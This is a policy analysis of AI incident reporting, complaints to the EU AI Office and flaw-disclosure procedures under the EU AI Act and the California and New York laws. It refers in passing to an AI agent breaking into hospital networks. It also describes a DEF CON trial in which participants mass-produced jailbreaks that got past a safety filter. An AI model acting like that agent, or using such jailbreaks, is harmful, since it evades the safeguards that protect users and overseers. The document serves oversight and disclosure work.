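| What happened? | Chain of events | "Short and plain statement" | Between the two states |
| Why does it qualify? | The harm and its victims | Reasons it is a critical safety incident | Between the two states |
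| Did it involve internal use of the model? | Not a listed item | Yes or no | Between the two states |
| Which model was it, and what shows its involvement? | Both | No separate fields | No, only the EU asks |
| What has the company done, and what should authorities do? | Both | No separate fields | No, only the EU asks |

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lists the same four items as SB 53, so the developer could send both states the same report on 6 March. If it waited until California's deadline of 18 March to report there, it would probably know more by then and have to rewrite its answers.

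The EU report would contain most of the facts that the states need, but the developer would have to shorten it, explain why the incident meets the states' definition and answer their question about internal use. California and New York ask that question directly, which is useful because the EU dispute over the Hugging Face attack was partly about whether the Act covers models under test.

The three governments' records could then come to differ, because the Code requires follow-up reports, while the states allow but don't require a developer to amend its first report. By the summer, the AI Office could have a full explanation while Cal OES still had only the account from March.

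### When one government accepts another's report

California and New York can both accept compliance with a federal procedure in place of their own incident reporting. Cal OES or New York's regulator would first have to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with substantially equivalent or stricter requirements. The developer would then declare that it intends to follow the federal rules, and breaking them would also violate state law. New York, unlike California, would still require the developer to send it a copy of each report at the same time as it reports to the federal authorities.

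These clauses cover only US federal rules, so an EU report can't qualify. They also don't apply to the frameworks or transparency reports.

The regulators could still share what they receive. California can send incident reports to its legislature and governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". New York can send them to "other governmental entities", a phrase that may be broad enough to include the AI Office. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulation to share confidential reports securely among states. This would help officials in states without a reporting law, but developers would still have to file every report now required of them.

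California could also change its definitions of frontier models and their developers. The California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. It must consider international standards, but align with a federal definition if that suits the law's purposes. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance worldwide.

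The Hiroshima framework has the broadest aims. The OECD (2026) says it is aligning the framework with several risk management systems to promote interoperability, and that more than 50 companies have pledged to complete it. But the framework covers an organisation's general practices, so it can't replace a report on one model or one incident. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university observatory, found that the framework's flexibility sometimes made reports hard to compare, and that most reports contained few quantitative metrics. A company can, for example, describe its incident procedure well without disclosing how many incidents it has had.

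### False statements about catastrophic risk

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban isn't limited to official documents, so it could apply to a blog post or an interview. New York's ban has almost the same wording.

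The EU's approach depends more on who receives the statement. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. A provider can also break the Act by publishing a false training content summary, because the Act requires that summary. But the Act has no general ban on false public statements about a model's risks.

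Suppose a company's tests show that its model gives beginners substantial help in making a biological weapon, but its chief executive says in an interview that the model gives none. In California, that statement could violate SB 53. In the EU, it probably wouldn't violate the AI Act, although other laws on misleading claims might apply. The company would risk a fine under the Act if it repeated the claim in response to a formal request from the Commission.

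California's rule exempts statements that are reasonable under the circumstances and made in good faith. This protects a company that ran sensible tests, reported the results honestly and turned out to be wrong. It could also protect some statements that leave readers with a poor idea of the facts. For example, Anthropic's public statement about how much AI was speeding up its research was vague but consistent with its private estimate.

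The state penalties are small compared with the EU's. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the EU maximum is €600 million, while California's is $1 million per violation. SB 53 also has no civil penalty for smaller frontier developers, although the ban applies to them. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. In November 2026, the attorney general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading and endangering the public (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

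The fine for one false statement may therefore deter a large company less than the publicity and the cost of a lawsuit. Still, California's rule covers what a company says publicly about a model's dangers, which the EU's rule does not. Most people learn about those dangers from the company's public statements and never see its answers to the Commission.

### One format or several

The case for a single format is strongest for incidents. In the days after the hospital break-in, the people who understand what the agent did should spend their time stopping it rather than describing it three times. A single format would also let software flag the discrepancy if the developer told New York that the agent had entered one network but told the AI Office that it had entered three.

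A shared format would also prevent double counting. Cal OES must produce an anonymised incident report each year from 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028. The Lyon incident could appear in both reports. A researcher who added up the totals would then count it twice, and might not notice without names or a shared incident number.

California's legislature seems to accept part of this argument. It found that developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent enough and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But SB 53 mainly standardises which subjects developers must cover. It sets no common tests or units for risk assessments and lets developers put the required information in a system card.

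Keeping separate reports also has advantages. The governments ask different questions because their laws cover different harms, and a form with all of those questions would be far too long to complete within New York's 72-hour deadline. Negotiators might instead keep only the questions that everyone accepts, which could easily exclude the one about internal use. A joint form would also be slow to change. New York's regulator can already add requirements by regulation, including for information after an incident, without waiting for the EU or California to agree.

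Separate reports can reveal mistakes too. If a developer's lawyers approve one account and send it to every regulator, any mistake in it reaches all of them. Accounts written for different purposes may contradict each other, but regulators can notice this and ask why only if they share the accounts.

A short common record would keep most of the benefits of both approaches. It could contain an incident number, the exact model version, the organisations affected and a timed list of events. Each government would add its own legal questions and deadlines. For the Lyon incident, the developer could send the common record to all three governments by 6 March, then correct it in one place as it learned more. The governments would have to agree on what counts as one incident, but each could keep its own definition of a catastrophe and decide how large a fine should be.

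## Complaints to the AI Office and what follows

A contradiction between two reports has no consequences unless someone gets a regulator to examine it. In the EU, a business that builds on a model can file a formal complaint about the model's provider, but a novelist or a chatbot user can't, even if the breach is visible on the provider's website. The business gains little by filing. If the Commission takes up the case, the provider can see the evidence, respond and go to court, while the business may never learn the outcome.

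### Who can prompt an investigation

Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the rules for model providers. It does so through the AI Office, which can start an inquiry without a complaint. The amended Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives four groups a formal way to prompt an inquiry.

| Who | What they can raise | What the AI Office must do |
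|---|---|---|
| Downstream providers (Article 89) | A breach of the model rules | Hear them before closing any formal proceedings that began with their complaint |
| The scientific panel (Article 90) | A concrete risk at EU level, or a model that meets the systemic-risk condition | Inform the AI Board before using its powers, though it need not use them |
| Whistleblowers (Article 87) | A suspected breach by a company they work with | Reply within the deadlines it has set itself |
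| National authorities (Article 88) | Matters on which they need the Commission's help | Supply information within 30 days in some cases |

The scientific panel's formal warning, called a qualified alert, must give reasons and describe the facts. It is better suited to reporting dangerous models than poor documentation. For example, if a provider leaves half its sources out of a training content summary, the panel can't issue an alert unless the omission points to a risk or hides that the model belongs in the systemic-risk category. A researcher with evidence can write to the panel, but Article 90 doesn't entitle them to an answer.

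Whistleblowers matter because the technical file is confidential. If a provider understates its training compute, an engineer who worked on the training run may be one of the few people who can tell. In November 2025, the AI Office launched a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a provider, including employees, contractors and shareholders (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can report anonymously and answer officials' questions through a secure inbox. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists breaches of the rules for AI models among the subjects the tool covers.

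The AI Office has promised to acknowledge a report within seven working days, decide within 14 whether it can handle the case, and give feedback on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. The directive works through the national laws of member states, so it may not do much for people who work outside the EU, such as engineers in San Francisco.

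National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers when this is necessary and proportionate for their own work. If an authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system, such as recruitment software, because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can send a request to the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. Other requests about models have no deadline, but the AI Office must answer within four months when a national authority asks it to investigate an AI system that the Office supervises.

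### The form for downstream providers

The Commission published its complaint form on 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a complainant must explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, give reasons for its complaint and provide enough information for officials to assess the alleged breach. The Commission encourages complainants to attach evidence. They can write in any official EU language, and they send the signed form by email.

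Article 89(2) also requires the complaint to name the provisions involved and the provider's point of contact. Some providers publish this contact. For example, Google's *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact* is a page where authorities and downstream providers can ask questions about the Model Documentation Form. It links to a separate procedure for copyright complaints.

The complaint can concern any duty in Articles 53 to 55, including those that mainly protect people other than the complainant. Neither Article 89 nor the Commission's instructions require the complainant to have suffered a loss. If the owner of the Slovenian hiking website built a route-planning assistant on GPT-6 Astra, the owner would appear to qualify as a downstream provider and could complain that OpenAI's training content summary doesn't name the websites OpenAI crawled. Without the assistant, the owner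 couldn't file this complaint.

Article 53(1)(b) entitles a firm to documentation even if it only intends to build on a model, but the Commission describes the complainant as the provider of a system already built on one. A firm that decides against a model because the model's provider refused to send the documentation may therefore be unable to complain about the refusal. It is also unclear whether a firm can complain about a model other than the one it uses.

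Complainants can't stay anonymous. PPC Land, a news site for the advertising industry, reports that the Commission keeps personal data from a complaint for ten years after closing the file, and that the accused provider can access the file to defend itself. It points out that a firm may have to file under its own name against a supplier it depends on. If that supplier later raises its prices or ends the contract, the firm may struggle to prove a connection to the complaint. The whistleblower directive protects individuals who report a breach, but Article 89 gives business customers no similar protection.

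### Two readings of Article 85

Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect "an infringement of the provisions of this Regulation" may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, a public body that checks products on the market. The AI Office has an online complaints tool based on this article, but the European Commission accepts complaints through it only about AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The Commission's instructions expressly exclude breaches of Articles 53 to 55.

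The AI Accountability Lab, which reported the missing domain names, therefore has no formal way to complain about the omission unless it also builds an AI system on one of the models. It can publish its findings or write to the AI Office, but the Office does not have to act on them.

One can reasonably argue that the exclusion is wrong. Articles 53 to 55 are part of the Regulation, and Article 85 makes no exception for them. Recital 170, which Springlex reproduces, also says that anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement should be able to complain. Only the Commission can enforce the rules for models, so it seems to be the relevant authority. The AI Office cannot redirect people to the Commission as a separate institution, because Article 3(47), quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89*, treats references to the AI Office as references to the Commission.

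The structure of the Act supports the Commission's position. The Act gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority only over certain AI systems, while its powers over models come from a separate group of articles. Article 75a, which the EU added in July 2026, lets the AI Office act on a complaint under Article 85, but only about those systems. If Article 85 already let anyone complain about a model provider, the right to complain that Article 89(2) gives downstream providers would be almost pointless.

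The Commission's reading is probably the better one for the AI Office's own tool, although only the EU's courts can settle the question. Even on that reading, someone might be able to complain about a model to a national authority under Article 85, and the authority could then ask the Commission to act under Article 88(2). The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *MDIA Regulatory Complaints Form* takes complaints under Article 85 from anyone. But according to a note on the page, last updated on 10 August 2026, the relevant part of the AI Act did not yet apply, which would have discouraged anyone who tried to complain then.

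The indirect route through a national authority is also limited. The authority can involve the Commission only when it needs help with its own tasks, and an incomplete training content summary may be unrelated to those tasks.

Even if a court preferred the broad reading, Article 85 would only require the authority to take a complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures. The article doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision.

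### When the model's maker also runs the chatbot

Users can complain about more when one company makes both the model and the product. Under the amended Article 75(1), the AI Office alone supervises the providers of such systems, so its complaints tool covers OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Office also supervises AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the courts. PPC Land notes that the tool's page lists fewer of these exceptions than the Act does, so a complainant who relies on the page could pick the wrong authority.

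These complaints can concern only the duties that apply to the chatbot as a system, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI. Since 2 December 2026, these duties have also included a ban on systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. According to the recitals of the EU's amending regulation, the ban can apply to a general image generator if such images are foreseeable and the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions.

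| What a person notices | Where they can complain |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT doesn't disclose that it is an AI system | The AI Office's general tool |
| ChatGPT produces a sexual image of a real person without consent | The AI Office's general tool |
| Another company's app, built on an OpenAI model, hides that it is an AI system | The national authority |
| OpenAI's training content summary doesn't name the websites it crawled | No formal complaint to the AI Office, unless the person is a downstream provider |
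| OpenAI's answers about training on users' conversations are confusing | Same, though data protection law may offer another route |

The complainant has to state the country where the incident happened and describe the alleged breach in detail. With the complainant's consent, the AI Office can pass the complaint to a national authority.

A complaint about a chatbot could still lead officials to a problem with the model. The AI Office can demand documents, inspect premises and order a company to explain how its system works, even before it opens a formal investigation. Under Article 75a, the Office may use what it finds only for "the purpose of this Regulation", and that regulation also contains the rules for models. So if officials examining a chatbot found that its maker had hidden serious weaknesses in the model, they could apparently use that evidence in a case about the model's documentation.

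In chatbot cases, the AI Office can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day that the company ignores certain orders, which is about €2.7 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion. It cannot do this in cases about models. Article 101, which covers model providers, gives the Commission power to impose only fines, although it mentions periodic penalties when it explains how to set the amount of a payment.

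*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 12 October 2026 the Commission published draft procedural rules for its cases about AI systems. The draft covers access to the evidence, business secrets and time limits for fines, and the Commission planned to adopt it by the end of the year.

### One complaint from start to finish

Suppose a software firm in Tampere sells insurers a customer-service assistant built on a large company's model. The model's documentation lists Finnish as a supported language and mentions no problems with it. But the model often misreads Finnish negatives, and the assistant has told customers that their policies cover damage the policies exclude. The firm asks the provider for its test results on Finnish and receives only a brochure. In January 2027, the firm complains to the AI Office that the documentation fails to give a good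 understanding of the model's limitations, as Article 53(1)(b) requires.

The AI Office can begin with an informal "structured dialogue" or go straight to a formal request for information under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information it covers, the deadline and the possible fines. For example, the Office might ask for every test of the model in Finnish. The provider risks a fine for an incomplete or misleading answer even if its original documentation was lawful.

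The requests sent in August 2026 were titled "Simple request for information", which could confuse a provider. Mätzler comments that they were less simple than the title suggests. Under the new rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request. Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from binding ones, and a model provider that fails to comply can be fined.

If the provider's answers aren't sufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself after consulting the AI Board. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. The Commission can require access to the model's parameters, its source code and the computers that run it, including all the access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider turn off any logging of officials' actions. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so an ordinary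 API connection would probably be enough for a question about Finnish negatives.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It usually has to choose them through an open call, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with model providers during at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate tests of dangerous capabilities, because some of the most experienced evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, have agreements with the companies they would examine, though the rule doesn't automatically exclude them. A provider can submit reasons why it considers an expert unsuitable.

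**Corrective measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with the documentation rules. Here, that would mean describing the problem with Finnish. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask for safeguards. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that refuses. Cornelißen describes recall as the Act's strongest remedy and says that until September 2026 the Commission had never publicly raised it over specific incidents. Recall would work poorly for an open-source model because people could keep the copies they had downloaded.

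Article 93 covers measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 but not with Article 55, which contains the duty to report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't report an incident, but it would probably have to send an information request to get the missing facts.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Wrong answers about insurance probably wouldn't qualify, but the same fault in a tool that advises patients on doses might. This power appears in the implementing regulation but not among the Act's powers over models, so a provider might argue in court that the Commission had no authority to create it.

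The Commission opens formal proceedings if it is considering a fine. Before deciding, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. If the findings arrived on 7 June 2027, the deadline could be no earlier than 28 June. The Commission can extend the deadline if the provider asks in time and gives good reasons.

The reply can be up to 50 pages long, with at most 4,700 characters a page, or nearly 40,000 words in total. Annexes that contain only evidence don't count toward the limit.

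The provider can also see every document the findings mention, with business secrets removed, but it can't read the rest of the Commission's file itself. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the complete documents on the provider's behalf if they agree not to share the contents with it. For example, the provider's engineers might see a redacted version of the Tampere firm's customer records, while an outside expert could check the originals.

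The Commission can fine a provider that broke the rules intentionally or negligently. For a large company the fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, but the amount must reflect how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. A company that overlooked a weakness in one language should pay far less than one that concealed it. The provider can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

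The Commission has five years from the day the breach ends to impose a fine. If the provider corrected its documentation on 1 September 2027, the limit would be September 2032. Each step in the Commission's investigation restarts the five years, so an information request in March 2030 would move the limit to March 2035. The final limit would be September 2037, ten years after the correction, plus any time the case spends before the Court of Justice. The Commission then has another five years to collect the fine. Some events can also extend that period.

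The firm's complaint doesn't restart the limitation period for fines, because only action by the Commission does. If officials don't act on the complaint, the power to fine the provider could expire.

### What the complainant can see and say

| Stage | Provider's rights | Complainant's rights |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Can see it later if it is part of the evidence | Gets a reference number, and a notice if the complaint is ineligible |
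| Information request | Learns the purpose, the deadline and the possible fines | None |
| Evaluation | Learns the reasons and can object to the experts | None |
| Corrective measures | Can be heard, and may offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk | None |
| Preliminary findings | Can see the evidence and reply | None |
| Closing without a fine | Gets a decision | Can comment first, if the proceedings began with its complaint |
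| Fine | Can appeal | None |

The Tampere firm's one substantial right, to be asked for its views, comes near the end of the process and is easy to lose. Officials don't have to ask if they study the firm's complaint, question the provider and drop the matter without opening formal proceedings, or if they open proceedings on their own initiative after noticing the same problem elsewhere.

When the right does apply, the firm has to comment without seeing what the provider told officials. Suppose the provider claimed that its model understood 97% of Finnish negatives in a test. The firm might know that the test used simple textbook sentences, but it has no right to see the claim, so it may never get to point this out. Officials could prevent this by showing the firm a summary without business secrets, but the regulation doesn't require them to.

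The firm may not even hear about a fine. The AI Office must publish its decisions on whether AI systems break the rules, including the companies' names and any penalties. Article 101 contains no such duty for models and only requires the Commission to inform the AI Board "as appropriate". The Commission could still announce a fine, and would have good reason to if it wanted to deter other companies.

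Complainants have much stronger rights under EU competition law. Under Regulation 773/2004, a business with a legitimate interest can complain about a cartel or a dominant company. If the Commission doesn't intend to act, it must explain why and let the business reply in writing. If the reply doesn't change the Commission's view, the Commission must reject the complaint in a formal decision, which the business can challenge in the EU's General Court. If the case goes ahead, the business receives a non-confidential version of the Commission's objections and can comment on them.

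Those rights have limits. The courts let the Commission choose its priorities, so a successful challenge may only force it to look at the complaint again. But officials who may have to defend a rejection in court have a strong reason to read each complaint properly and explain their decision. For complaints about AI models, the Commission promises an explanation only when a complaint is ineligible or outside its remit.

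The Tampere firm could try to challenge a decision to close formal proceedings by arguing that its right to comment also gives it the right to sue. No court appears to have ruled on this yet. The firm could also complain to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission handled the case, but the Ombudsman can't order the Commission to reopen it.

### The record so far and the AI Office's resources

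Neither the Commission nor the press appears to have reported a complaint from a downstream provider by early December 2026. The Commission treats complaints as confidential, so some may have been made without becoming public. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. No qualified alert from the panel appears to be public either, and outsiders might not know if it had sent one about the hacking incidents.

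The AI Office has few people for work this technical. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. The AI Office as a whole is larger, and Mätzler writes that it has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. In the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, the European Union calls on the Commission to provide enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but adds that this doesn't affect EU budget decisions.

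National authorities may not be much help at first. They need national contact points to ask the AI Office to investigate a chatbot, and member states were due to tell the Commission which bodies would fill that role in August 2025. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026.

In the same article, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Better complaint procedures would have changed little in that case, because Hugging Face didn't know whose models were responsible. An OpenAI employee with access to the whistleblower tool might have warned the AI Office earlier.

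The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) responds to the October draft for AI systems. The institute broadly supports the rules on access to evidence and time limits, but wants better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information and equal treatment of the parties on deadlines.

The first of these concerns applies to model cases too. Anyone who volunteers documents agrees that the Commission may show them to the provider under the rules on access. If the Commission asks a firm to mark its business secrets and the firm fails to do so, the Commission may assume it has none. If the Commission disagrees with what the firm has marked, the firm has one week to object to disclosure. A large company can easily meet that deadline, but a ten-person firm with only one lawyer could miss it.

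The procedure also has disadvantages for providers. Officials may spend a year preparing their findings and then give a company three weeks to answer. The employees who best understand the model can't read the complete file, and the Commission acts as both investigator and judge. Extensions, outside technical experts and a full review by the Court of Justice make up for much of this, while complainants have no comparable safeguards.

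The best argument for excluding most people from the complaints procedure is that more than a billion people use AI, and a small office that had to answer every dissatisfied user would have little time to investigate anything. Many users would also have no evidence about how a company trained or tested its model. A downstream provider is more likely to have test results and technical staff, and the documentation it complains about was written for downstream providers.

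This argument is much weaker for the training content summary, because a complainant can point out an empty field without secret information. The Commission could let anyone report missing answers without changing the Act, since Article 89(1) allows the AI Office to take the steps it needs to monitor providers. To keep the workload down, it could group complaints about the same summary and publish one answer to all.

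## Disputing a claim with the developer

A researcher who finds a wrong figure in a model report usually can't file a formal complaint with the AI Office, so the obvious party to ask is the developer. The developer has the data that could settle the question, but a correction may also embarrass it more than anyone else. Researchers have proposed several procedures to manage this conflict of interest, though the AI Act doesn't require any of them.

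### What developers accept today

The Act gives outsiders no right to make a developer review a statement about its model, and the Code of Practice covers only a few cases. Downstream providers can request more information. Rightsholders can complain about breaches of the Copyright chapter, as Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI code* explains. Neither procedure obliges a developer that signed the Code to reconsider what it wrote about its model. The Safety and Security chapter mentions reporting channels and bug bounties (rewards for finding faults) as examples of how to monitor a model after release, but it sets no deadline for answering the people who use them.

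Some developers voluntarily offer more than this. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 forms and schemes for reporting problems with AI, accessed between July 2025 and January 2026. Four of the forms came from developers.

| Form | What it accepts | Required fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Security vulnerabilities | 5 | Yes |
| Google's AI bug bounty | Security vulnerabilities | 8–9 | No |
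| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Security vulnerabilities | 4 | No |
| OpenAI's content form | Answers that break its policies | 6–9 | No |

A wrong test score in a system card doesn't fit any of these forms well, because it is neither a security hole nor a harmful answer. Developers also take criticism from outside evaluators, but they choose those evaluators themselves.

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. A customer therefore can't tell whether someone has already disputed a claim, or how the developer responded.

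### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

In software security, researchers commonly report a vulnerability to the vendor privately and allow time for a fix before they publish. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) adapts this practice to AI models. The main difficulty is that everyone expects models to make mistakes, so a spam filter that misses one email may still be working as well as its maker promised.

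One way to define a flaw is to compare the model with its documentation. The developer publishes a model card that describes the model's intent, including measurable targets, and its scope, including known problems that the developer doesn't plan to fix soon. Unexpected behaviour that falls outside this description counts as a flaw.

The reporter identifies the system, describes the problem, explains how it contradicts the card and attaches sample inputs and outputs. The reporter also states whether the problem is a single error or a systematic one. The report then goes through up to three stages:

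1. The developer checks whether the samples support the report.
2. The developer decides whether the behaviour contradicts the card. It can ask for more data, or reject the report because the problem is out of scope or the samples are unrepresentative.
3. If the developer rejects the report for any reason, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel.

Suppose a developer promises in the card for a malware detector that it will miss no more than 10% of malware, and a tester finds that it missed 30 of 100 samples. The developer replies that the tester picked unusually difficult samples and that the detector misses only 9% on customers' computers. The developer can't publish the customers' data, so the tester can't check this. The panel could examine the data in confidence and decide who is right.

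If the developer or the panel accepts a report, the system keeps the samples and reruns them periodically, because a fault can return in a later version.

The main weakness is that the developer writes the card and can limit what others can dispute by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues describe Mistral's card for one early model as too sparse for this process. They propose a "common use" clause, which brings a use within scope once enough people adopt it, even if the card never mentioned it. In the EU, a nearly empty card might also breach Article 53(1)(b) if downstream providers received nothing else.

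### A trial with 495 hackers

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a public trial of the idea at the hacking conference DEF CON in August 2024. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, running with a filter called WildGuard. The organisers deliberately wrote a model card whose claims no model could meet. Each report had to show that a problem was important, supported by the evidence and in contradiction with the card. Participants won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

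The judges sent most reports back at the first check, often because a single prompt that got past the filter didn't show a systematic problem. To keep people interested, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a wider failure. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request), so at the end of the first day the judges stopped paying $50 for those. One security engineer, frustrated by both the original standard and this change, learned to build systematic evidence and eventually won $2,350.

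Through the reports, the judges also found an error that the participants couldn't see. The system was supposed to refuse every request that WildGuard detected as harmful. Instead, the organisers had set it up so that it only prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, which made the system easier to fool.

Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The developer responded by stating in the model card that the model was not for legal advice. This made the documentation more accurate but did not stop the model from giving such advice.

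The trial provides little evidence about the appeals panel. Cattell and colleagues had planned one for the event, and Longpre and colleagues later wrote that an independent panel had mediated disputes. But McGregor and colleagues, who judged the reports, describe only a panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, with volunteers to help participants make their case. They also believe the event would have failed if the judges and participants hadn't been able to talk in person. A company that receives reports through a web form can't easily offer such conversations, and it may be less open to criticism than a developer that paid hackers to find flaws in its model.

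### One report for many recipients

A jailbreak that works on one model may work on several others, so a researcher may have to report it to each developer on a different form. In 2025, Shayne Longpre and others proposed a standard AI Flaw Report. Longpre and colleagues draw on that work in FLARE-AI, an online form that researchers can use to send one report to dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases.

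The reporter first states on the form whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form ends there and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, the reporter answers only the questions that apply to that kind of flaw.

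| Required | Optional |
|---|---|
| An identifier for the reporter | Steps to reproduce the flaw |
| The AI system | Statistical evidence |
| The type of flaw | Session identifiers, so the developer can find its logs |
| A description | Files, with a description of each |
| The kinds of impact | The policy that the flaw may violate |
| The time | Whether the flaw is already public |

The reporter can stay anonymous and download the report without sending it. The file is machine-readable, so recipients can load it into their own systems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that coordination centres could route reports by tag. For example, Meta could subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3".

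Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People who report flaws generally wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI on flaws they had found in real systems, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. It also doesn't format reports for the AI Office. A researcher disputing a test score would have to quote the developer's claim in the description, because the published sample report has no separate field for it.

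Reporting can be legally risky because testing a model for dangerous behaviour may break the developer's terms of use. The FLARE-AI team renamed a field from "Policy violations" to "Potential policy violations" because the original name seemed to make reporters admit wrongdoing.

A safe harbour reduces this risk by protecting good-faith researchers who follow agreed rules. McGregor and colleagues want policies that protect independent testers even if a developer has no reporting programme. The Code partly protects the evaluators whom signatories must give access to their models after release, but it doesn't clearly protect a researcher who tests a model through an ordinary account.

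### What a developer should keep on record

Dhar and colleagues combine the standard flaw report with Coordinated Flaw Disclosure to handle challenges to test scores. A developer that publishes an EvalCard should link to a submission form and name the team responsible for answering. It should also publish the criteria for judging challenges and the deadlines for responses and decisions. If the team confirms an error, the developer should correct the card or retest the model.

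This would take a developer little effort and would clearly improve on a general email address. But the developer sets its own deadlines, and there is no outside appeal. The draft card also has no field for the form or the team, although a developer could put both in the footnotes.

Even a helpful team can't settle a dispute if nobody recorded how the company reached its conclusion. For example, a company that decides a safety score is good enough for release may have the test logs and the final decision, but no account of the rule that connects them. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) argues that when someone settles a disputed claim and others rely on the result, the record should let a later reader do four things. Brandes derives ten questions from these, and the last column of the table applies them to the release decision.

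| The reader wants to | What the record must contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the decision | The claim and who made it, why it was in doubt, the evidence, who decided, the rule and how they applied it, and the result | The safety team approved version 3 because it refused at least 95% of dangerous requests, although one tester doubted the marking |
| Know its limits | Where and how long it holds, what it doesn't establish and what must stay true | It covers English requests while the filter is on, but not Finnish ones |
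| Repeat it | The materials, the rule, and anything that can't be repeated | The requests and marking rule are on file, but expert judgement settled 12 answers |
| Challenge it | The grounds for a challenge and where to send it | The named team accepts evidence that the marking rule is wrong |

According to Brandes, a complete record is not necessarily useful or true, and the decision it records is not necessarily correct. Software can check that no field is empty, but a person has to judge whether the answers are specific enough to use. A detailed, plausible record can still be false, and detecting this requires evidence from outside the record.

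A record can be good even when the decision it documents is wrong. In one of Brandes's invented cases, the rule is to flag any change to a clinical trial's main outcome made after enrolment has begun, but the system flags a change made before the trial started. The record gives both dates accurately, so a reader can apply the rule, spot the mistake and send an objection to the right place.

Brandes tested the format's basic check on 164 versions of three invented records, each version containing one defect. The check caught all 51 versions that lacked a required section, but none of the other 113. Brandes designed both the format and the defects, so these numbers don't measure how often such checks would fail in practice. But the missed defects show why the AI Office shouldn't treat a form as adequate just because software accepts it.

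### Fifty-eight letters to medical journals

There is evidence from medicine on what happens when outsiders send well-documented corrections to the organisation that published an error. Researchers running a clinical trial should decide in advance which outcomes to measure, such as deaths within a year. If they measure many outcomes and report only the favourable ones, a useless treatment can look effective. A developer that publishes only its best test score creates a similar problem.

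*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five were listed as endorsing CONSORT, guidelines that require authors to report their planned outcomes and declare any changes. The team compared each article with the plan from before the trial began, using a public registry if the full plan wasn't available, and counted openly declared changes as correct. At least three people checked each trial, taking one to seven hours per trial.

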